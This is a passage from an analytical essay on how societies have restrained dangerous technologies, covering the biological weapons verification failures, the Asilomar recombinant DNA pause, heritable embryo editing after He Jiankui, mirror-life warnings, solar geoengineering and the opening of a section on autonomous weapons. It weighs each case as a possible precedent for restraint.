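In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that editing could not fix it. Its negotiators argued that a cheating government could easily explain away equipment with innocent uses, while inspectors might learn the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. Daley observes that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, but he does not think this alone caused the protocol to fail. He also points to ordinary disputes over commercial secrecy, biodefence and export controls. Supporters of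 the draft replied that visits did not have to prove guilt to be useful, because a government that had to declare its sites and answer questions about them would find it harder to hide a large programme.

Some evidence from Biopreparat favours the supporters. American and British experts toured four of its institutes in January 1991. Their hosts insisted that the work was defensive, but what the visitors saw, including chambers for testing airborne germs, convinced them that it wasn't. Pasechnik had told them where to look, an advantage that inspectors making random visits would not have. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, but these ended within a few years because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

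Nobody has revived the 2001 draft. A working group has discussed compliance and verification since 2023, but in August 2026 Daley still described the convention as having no standing verification system. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, sees little interest among the major powers in any formal agreement of this kind. Russia used the complaints procedure in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories. Only China voted with Russia in the Security Council, while Britain, France and the United States voted against and the other ten members abstained.

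### Comparing the two bans

Inspectors have clearly made some difference. They watched the destruction of the American and Russian chemical stocks, so each government could give up its weapons without taking the other's word for it. In Syria they found false statements, collected evidence and eventually helped to establish who was responsible for chemical attacks. The biological weapons ban gave nobody the right to do any of this in Sverdlovsk.

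Inspections, though, do not fully explain why chemical weapons were disposed of in an orderly way while Biopreparat grew. The biological convention took effect in the middle of the Cold War, and the chemical one six years after it ended. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union was secretly developing both Novichok agents and biological weapons, and the world learned about both from people who had worked on them. If the Salisbury poison came from Russia, as Britain says, Russia kept some chemical weapons capability through twenty years of inspections.

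The weapons also differ in how useful they are to an army. Gas works within minutes or hours, and a commander can aim it at a particular trench, though masks greatly reduce its effect. Most biological weapons take days to make anyone ill, and their effects are hard to predict. Lewis argues that they are easy to make but hard to use, and just as likely to infect the attacker. He exaggerates when he writes that nobody has used them except in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan carried out plague attacks, and anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001. But his general point helps explain why biological weapons have been so rare in war even though nobody inspects for them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried both kinds of weapon. Its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed nobody, while its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people.

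The small number of biological attacks therefore doesn't show that a ban can work without inspectors. Governments may have held back because of a strong taboo, as Sandberg suggests, or because they had little use for the weapons. The more frequent use of gas doesn't show that inspections fail either, since gas was always more tempting to use on a battlefield. Comparing the two weapons can't separate the effect of inspection from that of military value, because they differ in both.

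Iraq comes closest to showing what inspectors could achieve against biological weapons. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council gave UN inspectors the power to go almost anywhere in the country. For four years Iraq denied that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors traced its imports and found that it had bought many tonnes more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could have needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. The following month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted that it had put them into bombs and missile warheads. It is therefore possible to find a hidden biological programme, but these inspectors had years of access to a defeated country under sanctions, and no government has voluntarily offered anything similar.

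## Genetic engineering: moratoria called by scientists

Biologists have several times asked one another to stop a line of research because they feared its possible consequences. Three of these appeals concerned moving genes between species, editing the genes of human embryos, and building organisms from mirror-image molecules. No inspectors enforced the appeals, so their success depended largely on who could ignore them and what those people would gain.

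### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s researchers learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. Bacteria that take up this DNA copy it as they multiply. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague objected in 1971, and Berg postponed the experiment. By the end of 1973 other scientists in California had published a much easier method, and many laboratories wanted to use it.

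In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, to consider writing safety rules, and proposed an international meeting.

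As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the pause, although any competent molecular biology laboratory could have ignored the letter and gained a head start on results that its rivals also wanted. The head start was worth little unless the laboratory published, and then journals, funders and colleagues would have known what it had done. Sandberg thinks bans affect research more than they affect criminals because researchers usually work openly and want funding and prestige. Laboratories also lost little by waiting, because the delay was meant to be short and everyone else was waiting too.

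In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the moratorium. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that the participants wanted most of the work to resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as air locks, and others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

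| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting unidentified pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
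| High | The more dangerous experiments that might make a germ more harmful | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too high for now | Copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, or genes for toxins | None good enough, so the experiments should wait |

The pause on most experiments lasted about seven months. In June 1976 the NIH issued its own rules, with four levels of physical containment and a list of forbidden experiments. Researchers funded by the NIH had to follow them, but private companies could choose whether to.

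By then laboratories had a commercial as well as a scientific motive to break the rules, because several teams were racing to make insulin in bacteria, which promised a large market among diabetics. In 1977 a team at the University of California in San Francisco put the rat insulin gene into a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and started again with an approved carrier. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to work with the human gene, because the laboratory had the strict containment that the rules required. Genentech, founded two years earlier, won the race in partnership with scientists at a Californian hospital. They built the gene chemically, which avoided the restrictions on DNA taken from human cells.

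The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. It did so partly because tests had shown that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut, and that virus DNA inside it rarely infected mice. Scientists had also lobbied hard against stricter laws, and Congress passed none of the bills it considered in 1977. American regulators approved insulin made by bacteria in 1982, and farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996.

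Recombinant DNA was therefore delayed briefly and then widely deployed. This fits the popular claim that people use what they can build, because the scientists never meant to give the technology up. They wanted time to learn whether it was safe, and Berg and colleagues had said from the start that precautions should be strictest at the beginning. The pause is good evidence that competing laboratories can stop together for a few months, but weak evidence about whether they would have stopped permanently if the risks had turned out to be real.

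Critics objected to how the scientists had handled the moratorium. The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety and left out both the genetic alteration of human beings and biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was then secretly developing. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes those present as "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. People who lived near the laboratories had no say until some demanded one. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months, until a panel of residents decided they could go ahead with extra precautions.

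A narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. The 140 participants were unlikely to settle the ethics of altering human beings in four days, and had they tried, they might have left without any laboratory rules either. But the scientists also had a strong interest in getting back to work, and they chose the questions that were easiest to answer in a way that allowed it. The question of altering human beings was still open forty years later, when doing it had become much easier.

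### Editing human embryos

CRISPR, which researchers developed as an editing tool in 2012, lets them cut DNA at a chosen place cheaply and fairly accurately. Editing an adult patient's blood cells affects only that patient, but heritable editing changes an early embryo, and the change can reach every cell in the body, including the eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations.

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate. They supported laboratory research on embryos, and deliberately avoided calling their position a moratorium. They did not explain how to recognise broad agreement, or what would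 happen to a scientist who went ahead without it.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead. At the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, he claimed to have edited the genes of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A third edited child was born the next year. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and practised medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

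He needed only a small team, equipment that many laboratories own, and the help of fertility doctors. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none made them public. He seems to have expected fame, and he hired an American publicist before the announcement. The girls gained little, because doctors could already stop a father with HIV from infecting his children by washing his sperm. Their parents may not have wanted editing for its own sake, since Chinese rules kept people with HIV out of fertility clinics and He was offering a treatment they could not easily get elsewhere.

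When many people can act independently, one of them can break an informal ban. Thousands of people had the skills to make heritable edits to human embryos, and nearly all of them held back, but He Jiankui went ahead. No further births of edited children have been confirmed since the three from his work, although the technique has improved. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos for deaf couples. The Russian health ministry called this premature, and he did not go ahead.

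The scandal led scientists to argue over whether to make the ban more formal. In March 2019 eighteen of them, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on editing that leads to a pregnancy. They suggested it last about five years, after which each country could allow particular uses if it gave public notice and met certain conditions. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, strongly backed the proposal, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*. David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar and chaired the 2015 summit, thought firm rules were poorly suited to a fast-changing technology.

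Governments had more influence on anyone thinking of copying He. In 2021 a new Chinese law made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison. A survey published in 2020 found that, of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited heritable editing and none expressly allowed it. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* lists the United States among the places that ban it. The American ban, however, is a clause that Congress has added to its spending laws since 2015 and has to keep renewing. The clause stops regulators from considering an application to try heritable editing. In 2024 South Africa published research guidelines that set conditions for heritable editing, and lawyers disagree about whether its health law forbids it.

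In 2025 the San Francisco company Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether it could edit embryos safely, and Manhattan Genomics, a New York company, announced similar plans. Both said they wanted to prevent inherited disease. A company has more to gain than He did because it could sell the procedure to many couples. It could also move to a country with weaker laws.

In May 2025, three societies that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing. ISCT (2025), one of the three, argued that heritable editing has not been shown to be safe, that it has few uses while other treatments are improving quickly, and that there is no ethical agreement on it. The call has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on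 genome editing of the human germline*. The societies repeated it that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), which criticised commercial efforts to make the practice seem normal. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) made much the same case in August 2026.

Two of these reasons could disappear. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few of them need editing. But if editing became safe, and clinics could offer advantages that testing cannot, demand might be much larger. The ban would then have to rest mostly on the ethical objection. The societies' members also have a commercial reason to support the ban, since a scandal over edited babies could frighten patients and regulators away from the non-heritable gene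 therapies they sell.

Human reproductive cloning is a useful comparison because people feared it just as much and, as Sandberg notes, hardly anyone wanted it. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many countries banned cloning people. The United States still has no federal law against it. In 2002, a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof, and no credible case has followed. Pet owners do want clones, and companies sell cloned dogs for tens of thousands of dollars.

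Low demand explains the absence of cloned children better than law does, since a determined customer could have gone to a country without a ban. Demand is low partly because cloning is dangerous. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they got two live births from 79 embryos, and few people would accept those odds for a child. If cloning became reliable, some infertile couples might want it. Heritable editing already has more companies and investors behind it than human cloning ever had, so the absence of cloned children is not a good reason to expect the ban on editing to last.

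### Mirror life

Many biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves. In all known life, the building blocks of proteins are left-handed and those of DNA are right-handed. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, which last longer in the body and may make good drugs. Mirror life, which nobody has built, would be an organism made entirely of mirror-image molecules.

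In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria, even with built-in safety measures, unless compelling evidence emerged that they were not extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders not to pay for the work and governments to consider laws against it. They also wanted controls on a few of the components needed to make the bacteria, but no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules.

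They thought the ability to create mirror life was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments. Writing in Think Global Health in 2025, two of them estimated 10 to 30 years and said they knew of no scientist who still had mirror life as a long-term goal. Both timelines are expert judgements about research that nobody has done yet.

Some signatories of the warning had previously wanted to build mirror life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded about $3 million for work towards synthetic mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names two biochemists, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who once hoped to help create mirror life and now argue against it. They gave up their own ambition, which makes their warning more credible than one from people who had nothing to give up.

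Many others have since joined them. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the first, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that mirror life should not exist unless future research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some American funders have refused to support its creation, and the ethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's public research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. A biosecurity expert quoted in the same article was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium immediately.

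Not everyone accepts the warning in full. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one scientist's complaint that it contained too little on how immune systems might respond and on the many drugs that might work. The scientists who issued the warning had considered both, but concluded that most defences would be weakened and that drugs could not protect whole ecosystems. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026), British government advisers have also pointed out that a mirror bacterium might be less able to infect ordinary cells. Asimov Press notes that the 300-page report behind the warning uses "may" and "possible" hundreds of times. Such uncertainty is hard to avoid, since nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one.

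Scientists disagree more about where to stop. The UK Government's *Mirror life* reports that experts convened by its chief scientific adviser in January 2025 thought regulators should clearly separate mirror molecules from anything that can reproduce. But someone could assemble many harmless components before crossing that line. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that some scientists would stop earlier, at a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. An earlier line is safer, but more people would have reason to oppose it because it would forbid more research with possible medical uses.

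The first binding rule came on 20 July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that prohibits federal funding for several kinds of dangerous research on germs and other biological agents, including, in a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report forbidden work can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Universities that receive such money must also report forbidden work that someone else pays for. According to another footnote, stopping privately funded research would need a new law. Agencies have until January 2027 to publish detailed guidance.

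Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on dangerous research, said the wider policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Other critics expect its vague wording to discourage useful work on infectious diseases. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Huxiu also reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life, and that some scientists thought a ban was premature.

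Much research can continue under a ban on federal funding if others pay for it. In 1996 Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Sandberg describes how private funders kept the field going and American states put in money so that it would not move abroad. These funders expected embryonic stem cells to lead to cures. Few people expect anything comparable from mirror bacteria, because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules in other ways. A similar funding ban may therefore hold back much more of the work on mirror bacteria.

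### Why mirror life was easier to stop

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the halt in mirror-life research to five conditions. The researchers agreed that nobody could contain the harm, investors had not put money into it, the field was small, no state was racing to be first, and the pioneers were willing to drop their own work. The article claims that all five were necessary. One case can't show that, but the other two moratoria are consistent with the claim. The biologists of 1974 badly wanted to use their technique and went back to it within a year, and embryo editing now has investors.

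Timing probably helped produce several of these conditions. A scientist who gives up a project at least ten years from success loses a research plan and can find another. Once the project works, students have trained in it, companies have borrowed money for it and patients are waiting for it, and all of them have a reason to doubt the warnings. Sandberg describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people rarely pay attention to a technology while they could still easily change its course, but the mirror-life scientists paid attention early. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which already existed and gave their owners a strategic advantage when experts raised the alarm.

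Nobody can break the moratorium on mirror life today, because nobody knows how to build it. Later, a scientist might break it to be first, or because they think the danger is exaggerated. A 2026 strategy from the research organisation RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, adds that others might do so because they believe they could control the organism, including some who might want it as a weapon. RAND argues that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because after that it may be impossible to contain. It recommends that the United States work openly with China on shared risk assessments, since secrecy or a purely Western agreement could start a race to build it.

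The number of people who could break a moratorium on mirror life is likely to grow. Members of the UN Scientific Advisory Board have warned that the ability to develop mirror life is increasing, and the board wants international rules in place well before it becomes possible. Funders and universities can now influence nearly everyone who might attempt the work, because it is expensive and needs a large laboratory, but they will have less influence if it becomes cheap.

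For now, the halt is mostly a promise about a decision that scientists will face in the 2030s or later. Mirror life may also prove much harder to make than expected, or less dangerous, and in either case its absence would be little evidence of whether people can resist a technology that works. Good evidence of restraint would require a laboratory that had the money and ability to finish a mirror bacterium within a year or two and still chose not to.

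## Solar geoengineering: feasible and cheap, but not deployed at scale

Solar geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Volcanic eruptions have already cooled the Earth this way by putting particles high in the atmosphere. Published estimates put the cost of solar geoengineering far below that of the damage it might prevent, yet no country has tried it. This looks like a strong counterexample to the claim that people deploy every powerful technology they can build, provided that somebody could have deployed it and had good reason to.

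### How particles would cool the planet

The best-studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release a gas such as sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form tiny droplets that scatter sunlight. Burning fossil fuels already puts a great deal of sulphur into the lower atmosphere, but it falls out within days or weeks. In the stratosphere the particles usually last 12 to 18 months, as Roberts (2026) explains in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*

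The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The planet cooled by about 0.5°C over the next two years and then warmed again. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) estimates that an artificial sunshade would need to block about 1% of incoming sunlight. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, so blocking 1% would remove about 2.4 watts, roughly 60% of the extra heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

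The single eruption of Pinatubo is good evidence that particles cool the planet, but it is a poor test of a layer that people would have to maintain for decades. Carbon dioxide would keep building up and making the oceans more acidic. If the flights suddenly stopped, the warming that the particles had masked would return within one to three years, an effect researchers call termination shock. The particles might also damage the ozone layer and shift rainfall. Scientists still disagree by a factor of two about some of the particles' basic physics.

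### The costs and who would gain

The research group AI Impacts studied geoengineering as a possible precedent for restraint on AI. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Other estimates of the cost are mostly higher. They include an early one in *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) and a more recent one from Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*

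| Source | Direct cost per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | $1–10 billion | Stopping or reversing global warming |
| Weitzman | About $8 billion | Offsetting the warming projected for this century |
| *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* | $10–30 billion | Lifting a million tonnes of material into the stratosphere |
| Horton and colleagues | Tens of billions | A large-scale deployment |

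All of these figures are far below the roughly $4 trillion a year that reaching net zero emissions would cost, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited in *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024). But the comparison overstates geoengineering's advantage, because geoengineering would leave the cause of the warming in place. AI Impacts also allows for up to about $100 billion a year in indirect costs, such as lower output from solar panels.

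AI Impacts estimates that the benefit of solar geoengineering is about a thousand times its direct cost, but that benefit is spread across the whole world. It estimates that a large country acting alone would come out ahead by only about $10 billion a year. That country might lose money if the true cost is several tens of billions, as Horton and colleagues suggest.

### The free-driver problem

Countries are slow to cut emissions partly because each pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each would like to free ride on the others. Weitzman argued that geoengineering creates the opposite problem, because it is so cheap that one country could cool the whole planet, including countries that object. He called this the free-driver problem.

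If cooling costs almost nothing, the country that wants the most of it sets the level for everyone. Suppose five countries want 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1°C of cooling. If the fourth country provides 0.5°C, the fifth will add another 0.5°C, and the others cannot remove it.

Weitzman proposed requiring a supermajority vote for any increase in cooling. In his model, the right threshold depends on how much worse too much cooling is than too little. If too much cooling harms each country three times as much as an equal shortfall, an increase should need three-quarters of the votes. Only three of the five countries in the example want any cooling, so there would not be enough votes to start it.

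No such voting system exists, so the theory predicts that somebody will eventually deploy solar geoengineering. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) predicts this, arguing that deployment becomes more likely as warming gets worse, because threatened countries may act alone or other countries may set up a joint programme to keep them from doing so.

Horton and colleagues dispute that many countries could act alone. They considered a programme that would cool the planet by 1°C by 2050, using one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year. The upper figure is about as much sulphur as the Pinatubo eruption released. The programme might need several hundred aircraft that can carry heavy loads to high altitudes, and no such aircraft exist. About ten countries could build them, but only the United States and China are powerful enough to go ahead against strong opposition. In *Navigating Plan C*, SRM360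 expects any country that tried it alone to face sanctions, diplomatic isolation or worse.

Weitzman had said that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could deploy solar geoengineering "if unopposed", and most of the disagreement is about whether it would be unopposed. Horton and colleagues also chose an extreme programme, which they don't consider sensible. A slower one would need fewer aircraft at first, and several smaller countries could share the work. Still, the chance of deployment may depend mainly on two governments, rather than on dozens as it had seemed.

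### Why nobody has done it

For decades, most climate scientists avoided the subject. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the idea to 1974, but researchers published only one or two papers a year on it before 2006. Many feared that a cheap remedy would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay calling for research on sulphur injections in case governments failed to cut emissions. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

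AI Impacts credits Crutzen with breaking the taboo, although growing alarm about the climate probably helped. The taboo was never complete, since the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the cost of a delivery system in 1992. The taboo helps to explain why scientists knew so little in 2006, but not why nobody has deployed the technology in the twenty years since.

Scientists found it much harder to take their research outdoors. In 2012 a British team cancelled a plan to spray water from a hose held up by a balloon, after arguments over a patent and the lack of rules for such tests. A more ambitious project, Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), would have used a balloon to lift instruments about 20 kilometres up and release no more than about two kilograms of material, probably chalk dust. Propellers would then have driven the instruments back through the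 plume to measure how the particles spread and reacted with the air. The results would have improved computer models, and the release would have been far too small to affect the climate.

The Harvard team planned to test the balloon over northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted the Sámi and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had held discussions with the Swedish public, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called it off. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

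Opponents were worried about what the experiment would lead to, not about the balloon itself. Katharine Ricke, a climate scientist who studies geoengineering, told Undark that people have good reason to be anxious about this (*Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?*, 2024). The opponents were able to stop SCoPEx even though no law prohibited it, because the university had chosen to take outside advice and needed a partner willing to launch the balloon.

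AI Impacts concludes that large countries will not deploy solar geoengineering without outdoor experiments, and that opposition to the experiments has therefore prevented deployment. This overstates the activists' influence. They could stop a university from running experiments, but they would have had much more trouble stopping a Chinese or American government that badly wanted the technology. Such a government could have paid for its own tests and started designing the aircraft. None is known to have done so, which suggests that demand has been weak.

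Companies have had little to gain. An oil company might hope to protect its market by reducing the damage from its products, but the largest ones earn $10–25 billion a year and could lose customers in a backlash. A coastal city can usually protect itself more cheaply with a sea wall. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this uncertainty about who could capture the benefit as the main reason to doubt that geoengineering shows strong resistance to temptation. It also argues that regulators get more blame for approving something harmful than credit for approving something useful. Governments may reason similarly about geoengineering. If one cooled the planet, its neighbours could blame it for the next drought, while nobody could point to the disasters it had prevented. This is plausible but hard to check, because no government is known to have come close to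 a decision.

Much of the harm from warming is also still to come. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British Parliament, says that the planet had warmed by 1.4°C since pre-industrial times by 2025, and that current emissions would take it to about 2°C by 2050. Because particles would cool the planet within months, a government can wait for the damage to get worse before deciding whether to use them. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* questions whether there is any clear threshold for ending that wait.

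Low demand and a lack of suitable aircraft therefore explain most of the restraint so far, and opposition to research helps explain why the technology remains immature. If so, geoengineering is weaker evidence against the popular claim than it seems from the figures of $10 billion and $10 trillion. The restraint may also be temporary, since warming will probably increase demand.

### The pressure since 2022

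In 2022 Luke Iseman, a former director of hardware at the start-up incubator Y Combinator, released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without permission. His company, Make Sunsets, went on to launch more balloons and sell "cooling credits" to pay for them. "We shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it," he told Noema for *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023. By December 2026 the company had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

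Iseman ignored an informal norm much as He Jiankui had, but with far less effect, because a few balloons cannot measurably cool the planet. That would require a fleet roughly the size of an air force, so a person acting alone could cause a scandal but not the cooling itself.

Stardust Solutions has a better chance of supplying one. Three physicists, two of whom had done nuclear work for the Israeli government, founded it in March 2023. According to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026), it has raised $75 million and is developing its own reflective particles and equipment to spread them from aircraft. It hopes to sell the particles and equipment to governments. By comparison, POST puts total research funding in the field from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million.

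Reports conflict on Stardust's plans for outdoor tests. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that the tests could begin in April. That April, Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, promised not to run field tests until specific rules existed, according to Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026).

In May, three Stardust employees and a law professor called deployment premature in *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026). They proposed starting with tiny releases, moving to joint trials by two or three countries, and then bringing in more countries while keeping the effect on the climate too small to detect. Governments would then run tests large enough to cool the planet noticeably. The particles would carry chemical tags so anyone sampling the stratosphere could tell who had released them. This plan would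 make cheating easier to catch, but it would also give Stardust years of work and let several governments gain experience with its product before anyone decided whether to deploy it. Stardust's investors will expect a return, which the company is unlikely to provide if governments never buy the product.

Britain is also funding research through ARIA, a public agency that is supporting five small outdoor experiments, although the government says it has no plans to deploy solar geoengineering. When ARIA announced the experiments in 2025, only one concerned the stratosphere. It would send tiny samples of mineral dust up on a balloon and bring them back.

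Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025, partly because of conspiracy theories about aircraft trails. These laws apply to few of the people likely to attempt it. Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to a broader moratorium in 2010, but it is not legally binding and the United States is not a member of the convention. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for another moratorium on deployment.

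Opponents want a permanent ban. Hundreds of researchers have signed a call for an international non-use agreement, under which governments would refuse to deploy the technology, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents. Mary Church, who campaigns against geoengineering at the Center for International Environmental Law, reports support from African ministers and growing support among small Pacific island states (*Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, 2026). None of these countries could deploy solar geoengineering at scale, so an agreement would depend on persuading the United States and China to join.

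Scientists are becoming less reluctant to discuss geoengineering. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Governments may also come to want the technology for reasons unrelated to the climate. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing it for strategic advantage.

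### Whether blocking research is safer

People who favour research into solar geoengineering argue that stopping it could make a later deployment more dangerous. A government facing a deadly heatwave or a failed harvest might deploy the technology anyway, with untested particles and no agreed way to monitor them. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, warn that the consequences could be dramatic if nobody investigates the possible harms first.

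Opponents reply that research makes deployment more likely. Both sides could be right, so whether research reduces the expected harm depends on the size of each effect. Suppose further research raises the chance of deployment from 10% to 20%. It then reduces the expected harm only if it cuts the damage from a deployment by more than half. But if an emergency would push governments to deploy with or without further research, the research hardly changes the odds, and even a modest improvement in safety would justify it.

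Church doubts that research could make deployment much safer, because only a large and prolonged deployment would reveal the effects on the climate. A UN Environment Programme paper published in May 2026 also stressed how little small outdoor experiments can show, but called for more research. Small experiments could narrow the disagreement about how particles behave and show whether they damage ozone, but they could not show in advance how deployment would affect the Indian monsoon.

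Olaf Corry, a political scientist quoted in The Ecologist's *Weaponising solar geoengineering*, suggests combining a worldwide moratorium with internationally coordinated research. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this would let a country legally learn most of what it needed and then withdraw. But cheating in secret would be much harder than it was for Iraq, which could hide a weapons programme inside its own buildings. Particles in the stratosphere spread around the world, where other countries can sample them.

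## Autonomous weapons: negotiation during deployment

Several governments at war want weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves, whereas no government is known to have badly wanted solar geoengineering so far. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on such weapons since 2014, while armies, especially in Ukraine, have fielded drones that need less and less control by a human pilot.

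### Where autonomy begins

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Autonomous weapons do not need artificial intelligence, and armies have owned some for decades.

| Weapon | What a person chooses | What the weapon does without further human action |
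|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The target and the moment of attack | Nothing that affects the choice of target |
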